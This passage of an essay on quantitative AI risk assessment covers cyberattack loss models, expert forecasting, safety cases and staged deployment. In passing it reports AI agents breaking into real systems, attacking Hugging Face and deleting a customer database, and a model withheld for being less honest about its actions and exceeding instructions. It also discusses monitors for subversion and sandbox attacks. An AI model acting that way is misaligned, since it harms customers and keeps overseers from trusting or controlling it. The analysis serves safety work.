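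If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $200,000 of damage, the annual loss is $20 million. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the loss would be about five times as large. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if each factor is estimated at twice its true value, the estimated loss will be 16 times too high.

The risk model calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step, with the steps taken from a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For attacks without AI, the estimates come from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. These sources are incomplete because attackers mostly reveal their successes and many victims don't report attacks.

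To estimate what AI adds, the researchers asked experts what each number would become if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given task from one of two hacking benchmarks. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine took part. These nine assessed only one of the attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, which already required 50 estimates from each of them. They followed a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts give estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For the other eight attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human reviewed the results.

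In the models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss for seven of the nine attacks and lowered it for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts. When the starting estimate had a long tail of large losses, the simulated experts often replaced it with a narrower, more symmetric range, which lowered the average. A bank whose record happens to contain no very large loss would underestimate its expected loss in a similar way.

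The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more about quantities when the imagined AI could solve harder tasks. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently having overlooked that value, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total loss was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

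Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers to help experts find out where they disagree, and the nuclear precedent gives some support to publishing estimates for this purpose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partially rejected the first large reactor study in 1979, four years after it appeared, but reviewers could criticize the study's data and assumptions because it had stated them.

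A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubts that the steps are worth the effort and argues that experts may do better if asked directly for the yearly risk, especially if they know more about a model than its benchmark scores. This is plausible because errors in the steps multiply. But a direct answer gives others little to correct, and an analyst can obtain both estimates and investigate any large gap between them.

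### Beyond cyberattacks

Cybersecurity is a favourable case because it has decades of incident data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on biological attacks have no comparable database and must reason about attacks that have never occurred.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considered fault and event trees for analysing loss of control over AI systems, but chose other methods. One of these maps who or what is supposed to control the system and examines how each control could go wrong. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) keeps the older approach of tracing pathways from a hazard to a harm, but uses bands of likelihood and severity. The main difficulties it names include AI systems' ability to adapt to new contexts and how hard the systems are to understand.

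A tree also contains only the steps that someone thought of. Before July 2026, an analyst modelling OpenAI's cybersecurity tests would probably have treated each agent as isolated, since the tests were designed that way. The tree would then have had no branch for 1,200 agents sharing a message board.

### Are the experts any good at this?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast risks from AI, pandemics and other sources. Some were experts in these subjects and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Knowing the subject therefore gave no clear advantage, at least over a few years.

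Experts seem to have expected too little of AI itself. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months, both the panel's experts and its superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact.

Errors in forecasting AI progress do not translate directly into errors in forecasting harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most experts expected these abilities between 2030 and 2040, but *Forecasting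 biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model could already match such a team on the test.

The experts' error about the date is easy to see, but the 1.5% estimate is harder to check. Ten years without such an epidemic would barely distinguish an annual risk of 1.5% from one of 0.3%, because the chance of that happening is 86% in the first case and 97% in the second.

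*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* argues that tests of biological ability do not show how much to raise an estimate of the risk of an attack. It combines historical cases with expert estimates to get from test results to risk. A test may show that AI makes one step in an event tree four times as likely to succeed. The whole attack would then be four times as likely if the other steps stayed the same, but the test would not show whether the starting risk was one in a thousand or one in a million.

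### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Since no single method is enough, developers have begun to combine them in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It starts with a claim and gives evidence for each part of it.

A developer might claim that its agent will destroy a customer's live data in fewer than one in 10 million tasks. The argument could have three parts:

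- **A failure rate.** In simulated use, the agent attempts an unauthorised deletion in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks.
- **A rare-event test.** Testers use importance sampling to collect many such attempts and find that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100.
- **A limit on permissions.** The agent is not supposed to have credentials for live data, and an audit finds that fewer than 1 in 1,000 systems break this rule.

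The product is one in a billion, 100 times lower than the claimed rate. That margin would not cover an error as large as the one in the earlier example, where the careless systems made the true rate 126 times the product. The developer would therefore need a separate argument that the monitor and the permissions do not fail together. If it can show that no system breaks the rule on credentials, the other two figures matter much less. This limit also works against failures that nobody imagined, provided they require the missing permission. It stops working when a customer gives the system the credentials, so the claim includes the stated use.

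OpenAI wants to apply this approach before a model is finished. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation, but not deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would limit how often a model may recognise tests, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep records that agents cannot alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would each be able to veto a run.

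OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. He also wants attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents even if a safeguard blocks them. Precursor analysts would agree, because they use blocked attempts as evidence.

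In November, OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors examine some of the evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

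These claims are not independent. If monitors can't detect the reasoning, finding no attempts in tests and internal use is weak evidence that there were none. A single hidden fault could therefore undermine three of the four claims.

### Widening access in stages

Much of the evidence for a safety case comes only from use, but a developer can limit the damage while collecting it by releasing the system in stages. The developer widens access at each stage only if the record so far is good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: sandboxed research, use by employees, and release, with a safety review before each move. OpenAI applied the same idea to training in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while testing behaviour and safeguards on smaller ones.

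The size of each step determines how much can go wrong in it. After *n* runs without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/*n*. If total use then doubles, we can expect at most about three failures in the new runs, whether *n* is 1,000 or 1 million. The last column uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no other knowledge.

| Total use grows | Expected failures in the new runs, at the 95% bound | Chance of no failure in the new runs |
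|---|---|---|
| By a tenth | 0.3 | 91% |
| Twofold | 3 | 50% |
| Tenfold | 27 | 10% |
| A hundredfold | 297 | 1% |

A *stopping rule* can reduce these numbers further. If the developer halts at the first severe failure, the harm is limited to that failure and any others that happen before the halt takes effect. The developer has to set the rule in advance, because people under pressure to continue find reasons to do so. In June, two weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff advised that a run did not have to stop despite an alert. IT之家 reports that under the company's September guidelines, a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time.

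Developers can also stop a model before it reaches the next stage. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed that it was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to exceed its instructions. A forecast based on the previous model would have been too optimistic, but the error would not have harmed customers.

Stopping rules work only on failures that someone notices. Anthropic's agents broke into real systems in April, and a rule to halt at the first breach would have had no effect until the review in July. A failure can also finish before a halt takes effect. OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, so a 35-second halt would have protected the next customer but not PocketOS.

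If even one failure is intolerable, protecting later customers after it happens is not enough. Suppose society would accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe over a billion uses. The rate per use would have to be below one in a trillion, and showing this from a record with no failures would take about 3 trillion uses, 3,000 times as many as the release itself. Releasing a model in small stages reduces the number of chances for a catastrophe, but it cannot limit the harm from the first one. A developer also cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

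OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of its criteria for tracking a risk closely is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deploying models that reach "high" capability in such areas, and also requires them during development for models that reach "critical" capability.
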